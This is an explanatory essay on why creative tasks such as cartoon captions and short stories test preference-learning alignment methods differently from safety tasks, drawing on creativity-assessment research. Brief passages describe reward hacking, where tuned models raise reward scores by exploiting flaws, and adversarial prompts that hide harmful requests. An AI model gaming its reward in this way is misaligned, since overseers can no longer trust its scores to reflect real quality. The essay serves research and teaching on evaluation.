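# Testing Alignment Methods on Creative Tasks That Have No Right Answer

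## Preference learning and what changes when there is no right answer

Preference learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on judgements of which of two or more outputs is better. Developers use it to turn a language model, a program that has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing, into an assistant whose answers people find helpful and safe. The judgements come from paid workers, users and, increasingly, other AI systems. Much of the testing of these methods uses tasks where a grader can mark most answers right or wrong. Stories, jokes and poems are a different kind of test because people can say which one they prefer but have no correct answer to check it against.

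When a user asks a chatbot how to traffic children across international borders, the right answer is to refuse. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) gave its raters this question as an example of the greatest possible harm. People also have little trouble telling whether a model refused. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety study, two annotators read 185 responses to harmful requests and agreed in 183 cases on whether the model had refused.

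In the other, a user shows the chatbot a cartoon of aliens in a shopping mall and asks for a funny caption. The cartoon comes from The New Yorker, which publishes an uncaptioned drawing every week and receives about 6,000 captions from readers. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) presents more than 250 million ratings from 365 of these contests. It lists "Do you think death rays would be considered electronics or sporting goods?" as the human winner for the alien cartoon, while the editors' final pick was "Oh sure, now you look at a map." Neither caption is ground truth, meaning an answer key that exists independently of the judges' opinions.

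### How the training works

The process starts from a model that already answers questions in a usable form. The next step, as Lambert (2025) describes it in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to collect comparisons. A labeller sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers often keep only the choice for training. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other one; it need not be correct or even good. Zhang and colleagues instead built their pairs from readers' ratings of captions as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). They paired captions whose average ratings were at least three standard deviations apart, which kept close calls out of the training data.

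The comparisons then train a reward model, which scores outputs as people would. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces a single number. The link between the numbers and the judges' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If caption A has score a and caption B has score b, then

P(a judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

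Suppose A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives A about a 69% chance of winning a comparison. Scores of 101.0 and 100.2 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference. A single score therefore has no fixed meaning, such as "funny enough".

During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 if the judge picked A and 1.17 if the judge picked B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty. The formula allows for disagreement, since it predicts a probability, but it does not distinguish between kinds of disagreement. A gap of 0.8 fits equally well whether every reader picks A 69% of the time, or 69% of readers always pick A and the other 31% always pick B.

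In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If this goes on unchecked, the scores keep rising while the text gets worse. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language and readable mathematics that ends in badly wrong answers. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better.

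The usual way to limit how far tuning moves a model from its starting point is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training then maximises the score minus β times the divergence between the tuned model and the original, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution to this problem is a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(score / β).

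If the original model wrote captions A and B equally often, the ideal tuned model with β at 1 writes A about 69% of the time that it writes either. With β at 0.1, it writes A more than 99.9% of that time. This does no harm if A is simply the better joke, but if tastes are divided, people who prefer B will almost always get A instead.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It inverts the exact solution to recover an answer's score from the ratio between the answer's new probability and its original one. The score is β times the logarithm of that ratio, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the shared term cancels, and DPO replaces the reward model's score in the formula with β times the log ratio.

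Best-of-N does not change the language model. The model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This takes extra computing on every request. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chatbots.

When a task has right answers, developers can train a model without relying on judges. In mathematics, they can automatically build preference pairs from correct and incorrect solutions, or reward correct answers directly. Humour has no right answers, so training depends on judgements, and any flaws in those judgements, or in how a method uses them, remain in the finished model.

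### Five ways in which creative tasks differ as tests

A creative prompt has many good answers, which may not resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the captions for a single cartoon varied in meaning, with higher scores indicating more variety. The ten best-rated captions scored 0.745 and ten from the middle of the ranking scored 0.749, so the best jokes were about as varied as the mediocre ones. Refusals can also be worded in many ways, but for a safety test one wording will do as well as another. Captions could expose a weakness in reward models, which give each answer a single score. A reward model has to place a pun and a piece of deadpan on the same scale, even if readers who love the pun don't care for the deadpan. Lambert describes this as, at best, compressing many dimensions into one number.

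Quality in creative work also has no upper bound. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as "one-sided": a text is unsafe if it contains something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, and safe otherwise. Once a response contains nothing harmful, it cannot be made safer. A caption with no faults, however, may still be dull. Even the top ten captions in each contest averaged 1.82 on the three-point scale, short of "somewhat funny", which left plenty of room for funnier ones.

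Preference learning is harder when quality is open-ended, for two reasons. First, optimisation can keep raising the score long after the captions have stopped resembling anything in the reward model's training data, which makes creative tasks a natural place to look for reward hacking. Second, reward models have to judge merit rather than just spot errors, and they seem to do this poorly. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), standard reward models scored 52.7% on creative pairs matched for correctness and length, compared with about 95% on an earlier benchmark of more objective tasks.

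People also want variety for its own sake in creative work. If a thousand users ask for a bedtime story, giving them all the same excellent story would be a poor result, though giving a thousand users the same refusal to a dangerous request would be fine. Variety is a property of a set of outputs, and none of the methods above evaluates a whole set. A labeller compares two answers, a reward model scores one at a time, and best-of-N keeps only the top scorer. A model could therefore win nearly every comparison and still give everyone much the same thing. The degree to which outputs for the same prompt resemble one another is called homogeneity, and a test that grades answers one at a time will miss it.

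The novelty of a joke depends on which jokes people have already heard, and a widely used chatbot adds to those every day. Instructions for making a nerve agent, by contrast, stay just as dangerous however often they are repeated. A reward model gives the same text the same score until it is retrained, even if the text is no longer novel. Lambert makes a related point about the mathematics behind RLHF, which assumes that a given action always earns a fixed reward, although human preferences drift with experience. Creative tasks could show the problem with that assumption, because a plot twist that delighted the labellers keeps its high score even after the tuned model has used it so often that readers are tired of it.

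The last difference is that the judges' choices can't be checked against an outside answer. Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks the reader which is better. He contrasts this with asking who is president of the United States, which anyone can look up. Part of a poem can be made checkable, for instance by requiring every sentence to begin with the letter g, but the check covers only that requirement.

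Judges disagreed sharply in the caption data. Zhang and colleagues asked people to choose between captions by Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of 2024, and the ten best human captions for the same cartoons. Crowd workers preferred the model's captions 35.4% of the time. Robert Mankoff, a former cartoon editor of The New Yorker and a co-author of the paper, preferred them 1.6% of the time and complained that the model was too wordy. No calculation can settle this disagreement, so a researcher has to decide whose opinion to count. Such disagreements could reveal a method's dependence on its judges' habits, such as the liking for long answers often found in preference data. If crowd workers overrate long captions, a model trained on their preferences will learn the same bias, and a test that relies on their ratings won't detect it.

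### Safety labels are disputed too

The comparison so far has favoured safety tests, but their answer keys also come from people. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) examined how far those people agree. They had 123 Americans of varied age, sex and ethnicity each rate the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After they removed 19 careless raters, each conversation had 104 sets of answers to 16 questions about problems such as harm, bias and misinformation. A rater who answered "yes" to any question was counted as judging the conversation unsafe. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five more experts checked the label.

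The expert label and the crowd's majority verdict differed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. A safety test based on expert labels would therefore have different answers on about a third of its items than one based on the public's judgments.

Some of this disagreement comes from mistakes. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple set of rules to each rater's labels in the same data, to see what had led that person to say "unsafe". Some raters had judged the whole conversation, including the user's provocations, when they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others marked a reply as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the instructions were unclear about. Groups of raters also differed. College-educated raters objected to a reply recommending tea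 for a cough, while raters with less schooling accepted it.

Better instructions would remove the first kind of disagreement and probably much of the second, though Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a rule often means choosing between people's values. Instructions probably can't settle which of two captions is funnier.

Later studies also found plenty of disagreement, much of it by design. Li and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and picked most of the prompts from the middle of the range. Raters disagreed most about prompts of medium to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm cases.

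In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 637 people on 1,000 pairs of a prompt and a generated picture. Agreement among the raters was 0.24, where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. The researchers favored pictures that had split earlier raters, so this figure is a poor guide to agreement on a typical safety test.

Selection does not explain all of it. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a popular collection of prompts with safety labels, and matched the original label on only 72.5% of them. Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of AI models disagreed on how to label 10–20% of responses about drugs and weapons.

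Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. In *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, agreement on whether a response was harmful averaged 0.31 on a similar scale. It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping and fell to 0.09 for pity. Judging whether a sentence is condescending is much more like literary criticism than like checking for a refusal.

Still, disagreements about safety are more structured than these averages suggest. The annotators for *DisaBench* ranked the categories of harmful prompt in almost the same order and differed mainly in how severe they thought each one was. In the data of Li and colleagues, most of the variation in ratings lay between prompts rather than between people. Features of the prompt explained about 27% of the variation, while the recorded traits of the raters explained about 2%. Those traits only roughly capture a person's views,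 however, and individual differences did matter. When GPT-4.1 saw 100 of a person's own ratings instead of the group's averages, its error in predicting that person's other ratings fell from 0.254 to 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1.

People partly agree in their judgements of creative work, too. When Zhang and colleagues showed people two groups of ten captions, one from the top of the ranking and one from around the thousandth place, crowd workers picked the higher group a little under 60% of the time, and Mankoff did so 94% of the time. Safety and creative tasks therefore differ in degree. Clear-cut refusals are near one end of the range and caption contests near the other, with pity, flattery and evasive answers somewhere between. Creative tasks are useful because they show all five differences together and strongly.

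### What safety tests can show and creative tasks cannot

Because people nearly agree on clear cases, researchers can count the errors of an AI judge, a general language model prompted to rate texts. In the audit for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, one AI judge marked six responses as unsafe whose human reference labels were safe, and another marked seven. Each also missed one response labelled unsafe. With captions, people would dispute the reference labels themselves, so the same count would mix the judge's mistakes with differences of taste.

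Safety tests, unlike creative ones, also expose a model to people who are trying to make it fail. The testers behind the DICES conversations had instructions to provoke the chatbot over as many as five turns. Other attackers hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking one, which can mislead both the model and the people and programs that write the answer key. Among prompts labeled safe, new annotators in *Paved with True Intents* judged 18.7% of the adversarial ones to be harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others.

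Creative tasks mostly measure how good a model's typical or best output is, which is not enough when someone is attacking the model. A model that writes one good caption in ten can still be useful because the user can discard the rest, but a model that refuses nine attacks in ten has failed because the attacker can keep trying until one works. Developers still need tests built around attacks to find out how bad a model's worst output gets when a determined person tries to elicit it.

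## How creative work is judged: novelty, value and expert panels

Psychologists had to score stories, drawings and poems without an answer key long before anyone trained a language model on preferences. Computer scientists faced the same problem when they began writing programs that produced jokes and verse. Both groups had to decide what "creative" meant and whose opinion would count. Their methods record much that is lost when a labeller only picks the better of two texts.

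### Novelty plus value

Most researchers define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable. In a much-cited 2012 article, the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger traced this "standard definition" to the 1950s and called its two requirements originality and effectiveness. A random string of words doesn't meet the definition because it is useless, and neither does a caption copied from last month's contest, even a very funny one, because it isn't original. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, adds surprise as a third requirement.

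Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, describe how hard it is to turn the definition into a score. They propose a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the marks for originality and effectiveness instead of adding them. On scales from 0 to 1, the copied caption might get 0 for originality and 1 for effectiveness. A simple average would give it 0.5, the same as a caption that gets 0.5 on both. With equal weights, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so the copied caption scores 0 and the other one still scores 0.5.

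Novelty also depends on who an idea must be new to. Boden calls an idea personally creative if it is new to the person who had it, and historically creative if nobody had it before. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, she argues that researchers should concentrate on the personal kind because they must understand it before they can understand the historical kind. The distinction is hard to apply to a language model because its training text may contain thousands of jokes on the same subject, and readers usually can't tell whether the model composed a joke or reproduced one from that text.

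### Counting the unusual successes

Graeme Ritchie, a computer scientist who had worked on a program that made up punning riddles, wanted a way to test claims that a program was creative. In *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (2007), he considers only what the program produces, not how it works, on the grounds that people usually judge human artists the same way.

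In Ritchie's scheme, human judges rate every output from 0 to 1 on typicality, which is how clearly it is an example of the intended kind of thing, and on quality, which is how good an example it is. Judges of the riddle program had answered two such questions when they rated whether an item was a joke and how funny it was. Ritchie avoids asking judges directly about originality, because their answers would draw on everything they had read and so would measure historical creativity. He instead measures novelty through low typicality and through a comparison with the "inspiring set", the examples that guided the program's design.

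The evaluator then picks the cut-offs above which an output counts as typical or good, and calculates proportions. Ritchie lists 18 criteria of this sort. Suppose a program writes ten captions, of which six are typical and good, two are atypical and good, and two are atypical and bad. Its developer then tunes it until all ten are typical and good.

| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
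| Good outputs as a share of all outputs | 8/10 = 0.80 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Atypical good outputs as a share of all outputs | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0/10 = 0 |
| Atypical good outputs as a share of good outputs | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0/10 = 0 |
| Atypical good outputs as a share of atypical outputs | 2/4 = 0.50 | undefined, as there are none |

If the good captions have a quality of 0.8 and the bad ones 0.2, average quality rises from 0.68 to 0.80. A developer who watches only the average will see an improvement and miss that the program has stopped making unusual attempts, half of which used to succeed.

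Preference training does not have to do this. If the reward model gave the two atypical good captions the same score as the six typical ones, ideal RLHF training would keep their share of the good output at 25%. But if the reward model scored them slightly lower, by 0.2, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, were 0.1, their share would fall to about 4%. A reward model could easily score them that much lower if its training data contained few captions of that type.

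When the criteria are applied to real programs, the results can depend on the chosen cut-offs. Ritchie reviews a test by Pablo Gervás, whose program wrote four-line Spanish stanzas modelled on a 16th-century sonnet. Volunteers rated 168 of them. With every cut-off at 0.7, 24% of the stanzas were good and 5% were both good and atypical. Using the same poems and ratings, Gervás then changed the cut-offs. Lowering the one for quality to 0.3 raised the figures to 68% and 21%. When he lowered the one for typicality to 0.5 or less, no stanza was both good and atypical.

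Ritchie suggests taking the cut-offs from ratings of human work. In a study of computer-written melodies, 8 of 21 tunes counted as good when the cut-off was the average rating for human melodies, compared with 16 when it was the middle of the scale. Ritchie also objects to researchers who used his criteria as a checklist. Some criteria give higher scores to typical work and others to atypical work, so an evaluator has to choose the ones that fit the purpose and defend the choice.

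Two parts of the scheme fit language models badly. Nobody can list the inspiring set of a model trained on a large part of the internet, and Ritchie concedes that the set is hard to identify even for small programs. He also treats the outputs as a mathematical set, in which a caption that appears a hundred times counts once. He suggests checking how tightly the outputs cluster, as researchers now do for aligned models, but leaves open whether a wide spread is more creative than a narrow one.

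### What a single preference label merges

In 2012 the computer scientist Anna Jordanous published a more general method called SPECS, the Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems. The evaluator states what creativity means for the system, turns that definition into standards, and tests the system against each one. Evaluators may still choose different definitions, but readers can see which one each evaluator used. That would help in a field where, according to a survey by Lamb et al. (2018), the reliability and validity of many evaluation methods are in doubt.

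Preference data seldom meets even the first requirement of SPECS. A labeller who picks caption A over caption B may have found it fresher, or may have heard the joke before but thought it suited the picture better, and the dataset contains the same label either way. Suppose a labeller's liking for a caption is its novelty plus its value. A familiar but polished caption with 0.1 for novelty and 0.9 for value then ties with a more unusual one that has 0.6 and 0.4. The Bradley–Terry model gives each a 50% chance of winning, and a developer who later decides to favour novelty can't recover the captions' novelty from the scores.

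The labeller also has too little information to judge novelty well. Someone comparing two captions can't tell if the model has offered one of them to half of its other users. Rating novelty and value separately would preserve more of the labeller's opinion, but it wouldn't supply this context.

### Amabile's expert panels

Teresa Amabile, a social psychologist, wanted to know how people's surroundings affect their creativity. Existing tests were little help because most treated creativity as a lasting trait, much as intelligence tests treat intelligence, and many scored answers by the test author's own idea of what was creative. Some researchers used human judges instead, but often trained them to agree or gave them a definition of creativity, which made it hard to tell what their agreement meant.

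The consensual assessment technique, which Amabile published in 1982, rates creative work by averaging the independent judgements of people who know the field. Under her working definition, a product is creative to the extent that such people independently agree it is. In a typical study, participants get a piece of cardboard, glue and coloured paper shapes, and have about 15 minutes to make a collage that "makes them feel silly". Around ten judges, often artists or art students, then rate the collages.

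*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) sets out rules for expert panels. The judges must know the kind of work well, though they need not be good at making it. They work alone, and the researchers give them no training or criteria. They rate the works against one another rather than against the great works of the field, because by that standard nearly everything ordinary participants make would score at the bottom. Each judge sees the works in a different random order, because a shared order could itself make their ratings agree. When researchers try the method on a new task, they also ask for ratings of technical skill and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal, to check whether the creativity ratings just reflect how well made the works are or how much the judges like them.

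Preference labelling follows one of these rules because people compare texts with each other. It often breaks another because many developers give labellers written guidelines about what to prefer. It also lacks separate ratings that could show whether labellers were rewarding skill, appeal or something else.

Judges of graphic design may find it hard to separate creativity from technical execution. In pilot studies for *A CAT with caveats*, agreement among the judges was 0.56 for a T-shirt task and 0.69 for a typography task, both below the usual minimum of 0.70. One possible reason is that technical execution influenced the creativity ratings. Jeffries, Zamenopoulos and Green (2017) later told judges, in writing and again in person, to rate only creativity, and agreement rose to 0.92. The instructions may not fully explain the increase, because the designs in that study came from people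 ranging from complete novices to professionals with 35 years of experience, and judges agree more easily when the works differ a lot.

Judges normally learn very little about who made the work. Hennessey tested the effect of such information by showing undergraduates collages by children and adults. Some saw the makers' true ages, others saw the ages reversed, and a third group saw none. Both groups that saw ages, true or false, gave higher ratings than the group that saw none. Adults' collages labeled as children's work received the highest ratings. Only 6 of the 33 judges reported considering age. Naming an AI system as the author could plausibly affect ratings too, which is why the later experiments on AI writing hide the source.

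### How many judges a rating needs

Amabile measured agreement with the Spearman–Brown formula. If k judges rate the same works, and the average correlation between two judges' ratings is r, then

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The result is the expected correlation between this panel's average ratings and those of another panel of the same size drawn from the same pool of judges.

The formula follows from splitting each rating into two parts. One part is common to all the judges and accounts for a share r of the variation in ratings. The rest, 1 − r, is specific to each judge. Averaging k judges leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the rest by k. The common part therefore makes up r / (r + (1 − r)/k) of the variation in the averages, and multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the formula. The judge-specific part includes both carelessness and settled personal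 taste, and the formula does not separate them.

When the correlation between judges is 0.3, a single judge gives a reliability of 0.3, three judges give 0.56 and ten give 0.81. A panel needs at least six judges to exceed 0.70, the level at which Hennessey and colleagues consider it acceptable to average the ratings.

Preference datasets for language models often contain one label per pair of texts. The formula describes ratings, but its results can be converted into choices if the ratings follow a bell curve. Two judges whose ratings correlate at 0.3 would then pick the same winner in about 60% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Two panels of ten such judges, each choosing the text with the higher average rating, would pick the same winner about 80% of the time.

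A reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so random labelling errors partly cancel out during training, even if only one person judged each pair. Relying on one judge per pair does more harm in a test set, where each label is treated as the correct answer. It also makes it impossible to tell whether an odd choice was a slip or a minority taste. Errors that labellers share don't cancel out, however many pairs there are.

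Most studies of creativity in companies rely on one supervisor's rating of each employee, which Hennessey and colleagues call a violation of "a central tenet" of the expert-panel method. They mention a study in which two supervisors' independent ratings correlated highly, but note that the supervisors could have shared biases.

### Experts, students and keen amateurs

Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers have often used students as raters instead. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) tested whether this works. The researchers gave college students ten minutes to write a haiku on a science-fiction theme and collected 205 poems. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. The raters worked alone and didn't have to explain their scores.

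The poets gave lower ratings than the students, averaging 3.09 against 4.47. This difference would be harmless if both groups had ranked the poems similarly, but the correlation between their average ratings was only 0.22, so one group's ratings accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the other's.

Individual poets agreed with each other more than individual students did, although the student panel had the higher reliability (0.94, compared with 0.83 for the poets). Most of the students' reliability came from the size of their panel. Kaufman and colleagues used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of ten students and got 0.58. Running the formula backwards gives an average correlation of about 0.12 between two students and 0.33 between two poets. It would take about 37 students to be as consistent as ten poets, and their ratings would still differ from the poets'.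 The standard correction for unreliable ratings raises the correlation between the two groups only to about 0.24, so the disagreement isn't just noise.

This matters for preference learning because collecting more labels from the same kind of people makes a dataset more reliable without bringing it closer to expert opinion. Whether that is a fault depends on the product. Kaufman and colleagues compare the students' ratings to the People's Choice Awards, and suggest that a studio wanting to predict ticket sales might do better with novices than with critics. A company whose chatbot writes birthday verses could reasonably make the same argument for using novices' ratings.

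The result was milder for stories, where Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, report a correlation of 0.71 between the ratings of novices and fiction experts, though this required more than 100 novices. Ten novices again had poor reliability, at 0.53. Kaufman and Baer consider 0.71 possibly good enough to compare two groups of writers but too low for an important decision about one person. By the same reasoning, a large crowd might be able to tell which of two models writes better stories on average, but its verdict on a particular story would be less reliable.

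People with some experience of a field agree with experts more closely than novices do. In another study that Kaufman and Baer review, gifted young writers rated poems and stories, and their ratings correlated with experts' ratings at 0.78 and 0.77. Many people who rate films on public review websites are presumably enthusiasts, and the average ratings on those sites correlated with professional critics' scores at 0.72. The correlation for the average ratings of 129 college students was 0.43.

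Experts don't always agree. When the music researcher Maud Hickey had different groups rate children's compositions, three kinds of teachers agreed with one another and with music theorists, but the three composers disagreed with one another so much that she couldn't use their ratings.

For some creative work, it isn't clear who the experts are. Kaufman and Baer give the example of photograph captions and ask whether the right judges are editors or any well-read person. In one study, psychology graduate students agreed closely when rating such captions, but Kaufman and Baer treat ratings in fields without recognised experts as more tentative. The New Yorker captions have the same problem. The magazine's former cartoon editor and the crowd workers differed widely over captions by Claude, and it's debatable whether a cartoon editor is the relevant expert or just one reader with firm opinions.

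Novices can learn to score creative work much as experts do. Stephen Dollinger and Marina Shafran showed five novice raters a set of drawings with an expert panel's scores. The raters then judged 20 new drawings, and their scores for overall creativity correlated at 0.90 with those of five artists. This breaks Amabile's rule against training raters, but it resembles training a reward model on expert ratings. Kaufman and Baer doubt that the skill would carry over from poetry to short stories, and they question whether it would carry over between haiku and sonnets. The study also tested the raters on only 20 drawings, which is limited evidence for replacing the artists.

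### Whether agreement measures convention

An obvious objection to expert panels is that experts owe their standing to the current rules of their field, so a work that breaks those rules may look like a mistake to them. Kaufman and Baer acknowledge this paradox and cite the related Planck's principle, which holds that older scientists resist new theories and a field moves on when a younger generation takes over. The evidence for the principle is mixed. A study of reactions to Darwin's *Origin of Species* found that younger scientists were more willing to accept it, but a later study found contradictory results.

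Kaufman and Baer defend the use of expert judges by arguing that there is nobody better to ask. Prize committees consist of experts, and anyone who rejects a committee's verdict appeals to other experts. Expert opinions change over time, but Kaufman and Baer take this as a sign that fields develop. They also point out that most studies involve everyday creativity, such as a student's collage or a ten-minute poem, which is very unlikely to overturn a genre.

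Researchers disagree about what a panel's verdict is. Hennessey and colleagues hold that a work is creative by definition if appropriate judges independently agree that it is, though they accept that such judgements are tied to a time and place. Kaufman and Baer separate agreement from validity more carefully, giving the example of a group of non-experts who all name *Twilight* the best film of the millennium. They think a verdict needs both agreement and expertise, and Kaufman and colleagues had earlier warned that even experts can apply the wrong standards or have an agenda. *A scattered CAT*, a critical review by Cseh and Jeffries, notes that the consensual assessment technique has a reputation as a "gold standard". That label is generous, because the technique's results depend heavily on who sits on the panel.

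The reply about everyday creativity is convincing for the studies Amabile had in mind. Her collages have no further use once the judges have rated them, so a slightly conventional panel does no lasting damage as long as it treats the experimental groups alike. Preference learning, however, uses the panel's judgments to train a model. If the panel rates unusual work slightly lower, training can turn that small bias into a large change in what the model writes, as in the example where a gap of 0.2 removed most of the atypical successes.

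Requiring high reliability also favours convention. Hickey's composers may have disagreed because they were careless, or because they had strong and different ideas about music. Either way, their ratings dropped out of the analysis, and those of the groups that agreed stayed in. Researchers who follow the 0.70 rule will tend to end up with panels that already agree, and with types of work that people already agree on. The rule makes sense for measuring an average, but it's a poor way to find out which works divide knowledgeable readers.

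### Panels for stories by language models

In 2023 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted this tradition to AI fiction with the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. It is named after an older test by the psychologist E. Paul Torrance, which scores how many varied and original ideas people produce. The new test applies the same categories to a finished story through 14 yes-or-no questions. Ten creative-writing experts used it on 48 stories, some by professional authors and others by the language models of the time. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many questions as the professionals' stories. When the researchers had language models answer the questions instead, none of the models gave answers that correlated positively with the experts'. Those models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because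 separate questions can show where a story falls short.

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared experts, members of the public and AI judges on the same kind of task. They asked 60 people and 60 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, to write a story of at most five sentences containing three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The instructions ruled out the most obvious plot. Removing unusable responses left 431 stories.

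Two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience rated every story as the experts. Ninety-six members of the public rated 273 of the stories, and each of those stories received five public ratings. Three AI judges, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4, also rated every story. All the judges scored creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness on a five-point scale, and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each story.

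| Judges | Creativity of human stories | Creativity of AI stories | Correct guesses about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Public | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| AI judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The experts preferred the human stories by more than a point, while the public preferred the AI stories by about as much. The AI judges preferred the AI stories even more strongly. A developer who collected preferences from the public or from AI judges would conclude that the models already wrote better stories than the human writers, who were ordinary people rather than professionals.

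Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for features that predicted the ratings. The experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed in meaning from the others written for the same three words. The public and the AI judges rated such stories lower and favored stories with more distinct words. The AI stories were longer, more elaborate and more repetitive. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in them, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories.

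This does not prove that experts value novelty and other readers are won over by ornate prose, because difference in meaning may partly stand in for authorship. The AI stories resembled one another, so a story that stood apart from the rest was more likely to be by a person, and the analysis pooled human and AI stories without including the author as a factor. The experts also recognised the AI stories 94% of the time without being told who wrote them, so a dislike of machine writing could have lowered their scores. They found the AI stories less original, but the widest gap in their scores was on effectiveness, where human stories averaged 3.87 and AI stories 2.17.

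The panels have their own weaknesses. Two graduate students make a weak "expert" panel, although they agreed well with each other. All the human raters received definitions of creativity, novelty, surprise and effectiveness before rating, which Amabile's rules forbid. Ismayilzada and colleagues acknowledge that professional writers might have been better judges, but cite research suggesting that people with some training can be just as reliable.

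Separate rating scales were less useful than the definition of creativity would suggest. AI judges' ratings of creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness correlated at 0.92 to 0.99, so a story they rated highly on one scale almost always rated highly on the others. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.89 for experts and 0.64 to 0.74 for the public. Asking an AI judge to rate novelty and value separately may therefore produce nearly identical scores. A developer who wants to reward the two separately would have to check that the judge can distinguish them, for instance by testing it on stories that are original but bad and stories that are skilful but unoriginal.

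The AI judges also agreed closely with one another. Their reliability on the four quality ratings was between 0.86 and 0.94, compared with 0.43 to 0.71 for the public across all their judgements. The AI judges would be an excellent panel by the usual standard of the consensual assessment technique, but some of their agreement may come from shared biases rather than the quality of the stories. Companies train language models on overlapping text and tune them in similar ways, and under the Spearman–Brown formula, any agreement between judges raises the reliability, whatever its cause. If all three models overrate long sentences and rare adjectives, their shared error counts as agreement, and adding a fourth model of the same kind would raise the reliability further.

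Amabile's requirement that judges work independently kept human raters from influencing each other, but it relied on the raters already having different life experiences. Running three models in separate sessions meets the requirement without ensuring that the models have different backgrounds. Kaufman and Baer's condition for using novices is a better safeguard for AI panels. It allows novices' ratings to stand in for experts' only after the two have been shown to match on the kind of work being judged. In this study, the AI panel's ratings and the experts' ratings pointed in opposite directions.

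## Why evaluators disagree

Two readers may choose different captions for the same cartoon because one of them is tired and would choose differently tomorrow. They may also use different criteria, with one judging how well the joke suits the drawing and the other judging the joke alone. A reader who has seen thousands of captions may recognise a stock joke that seems fresh to a newcomer. Two attentive, equally experienced readers who understand the task in the same way may still have different tastes.

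The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause, which can't be read from the preference label alone. Collecting more labels averages out mistakes, clearer instructions can bring people's criteria closer together, and a developer can choose whether to hire experts or ordinary readers. None of these remedies will produce a caption that suits readers with different tastes equally well.

### Splitting a rating into parts

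Psychologists can separate some of these causes by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item + judge + judge-by-item + residual

Suppose captions average 3.0 on a five-point scale, and a reader, Maria, gives one of them 4.0. Readers generally rate this caption 1.0 above average, which is the item effect. Maria is a harsh judge who rates everything 0.5 lower, which is the judge effect. She loves puns, so she gives this one an extra 1.0, which is the judge-by-item effect. She was also distracted and rated it 0.5 lower than she normally would, which is the residual.

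The item effect reflects shared taste, and the judge-by-item effect reflects private taste, meaning one person's stable preferences. If everyone rates each caption once, researchers can calculate the caption's average and Maria's average, but the effects of her love of puns and her distraction are combined in a single leftover of +0.5. Ratings from a thousand more readers wouldn't separate the two, because they don't show whether Maria would give the same answer again.

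If she rates the caption again a week later, her extra point for the pun should return, but the effect of the distraction probably won't. Across many judges and captions, the covariance between the leftovers from the two sessions estimates the variance of private taste, and whatever doesn't repeat counts as noise. The sessions are a week apart because people who remember and copy their first ratings would make noise look like taste, and the gap makes that harder to do.

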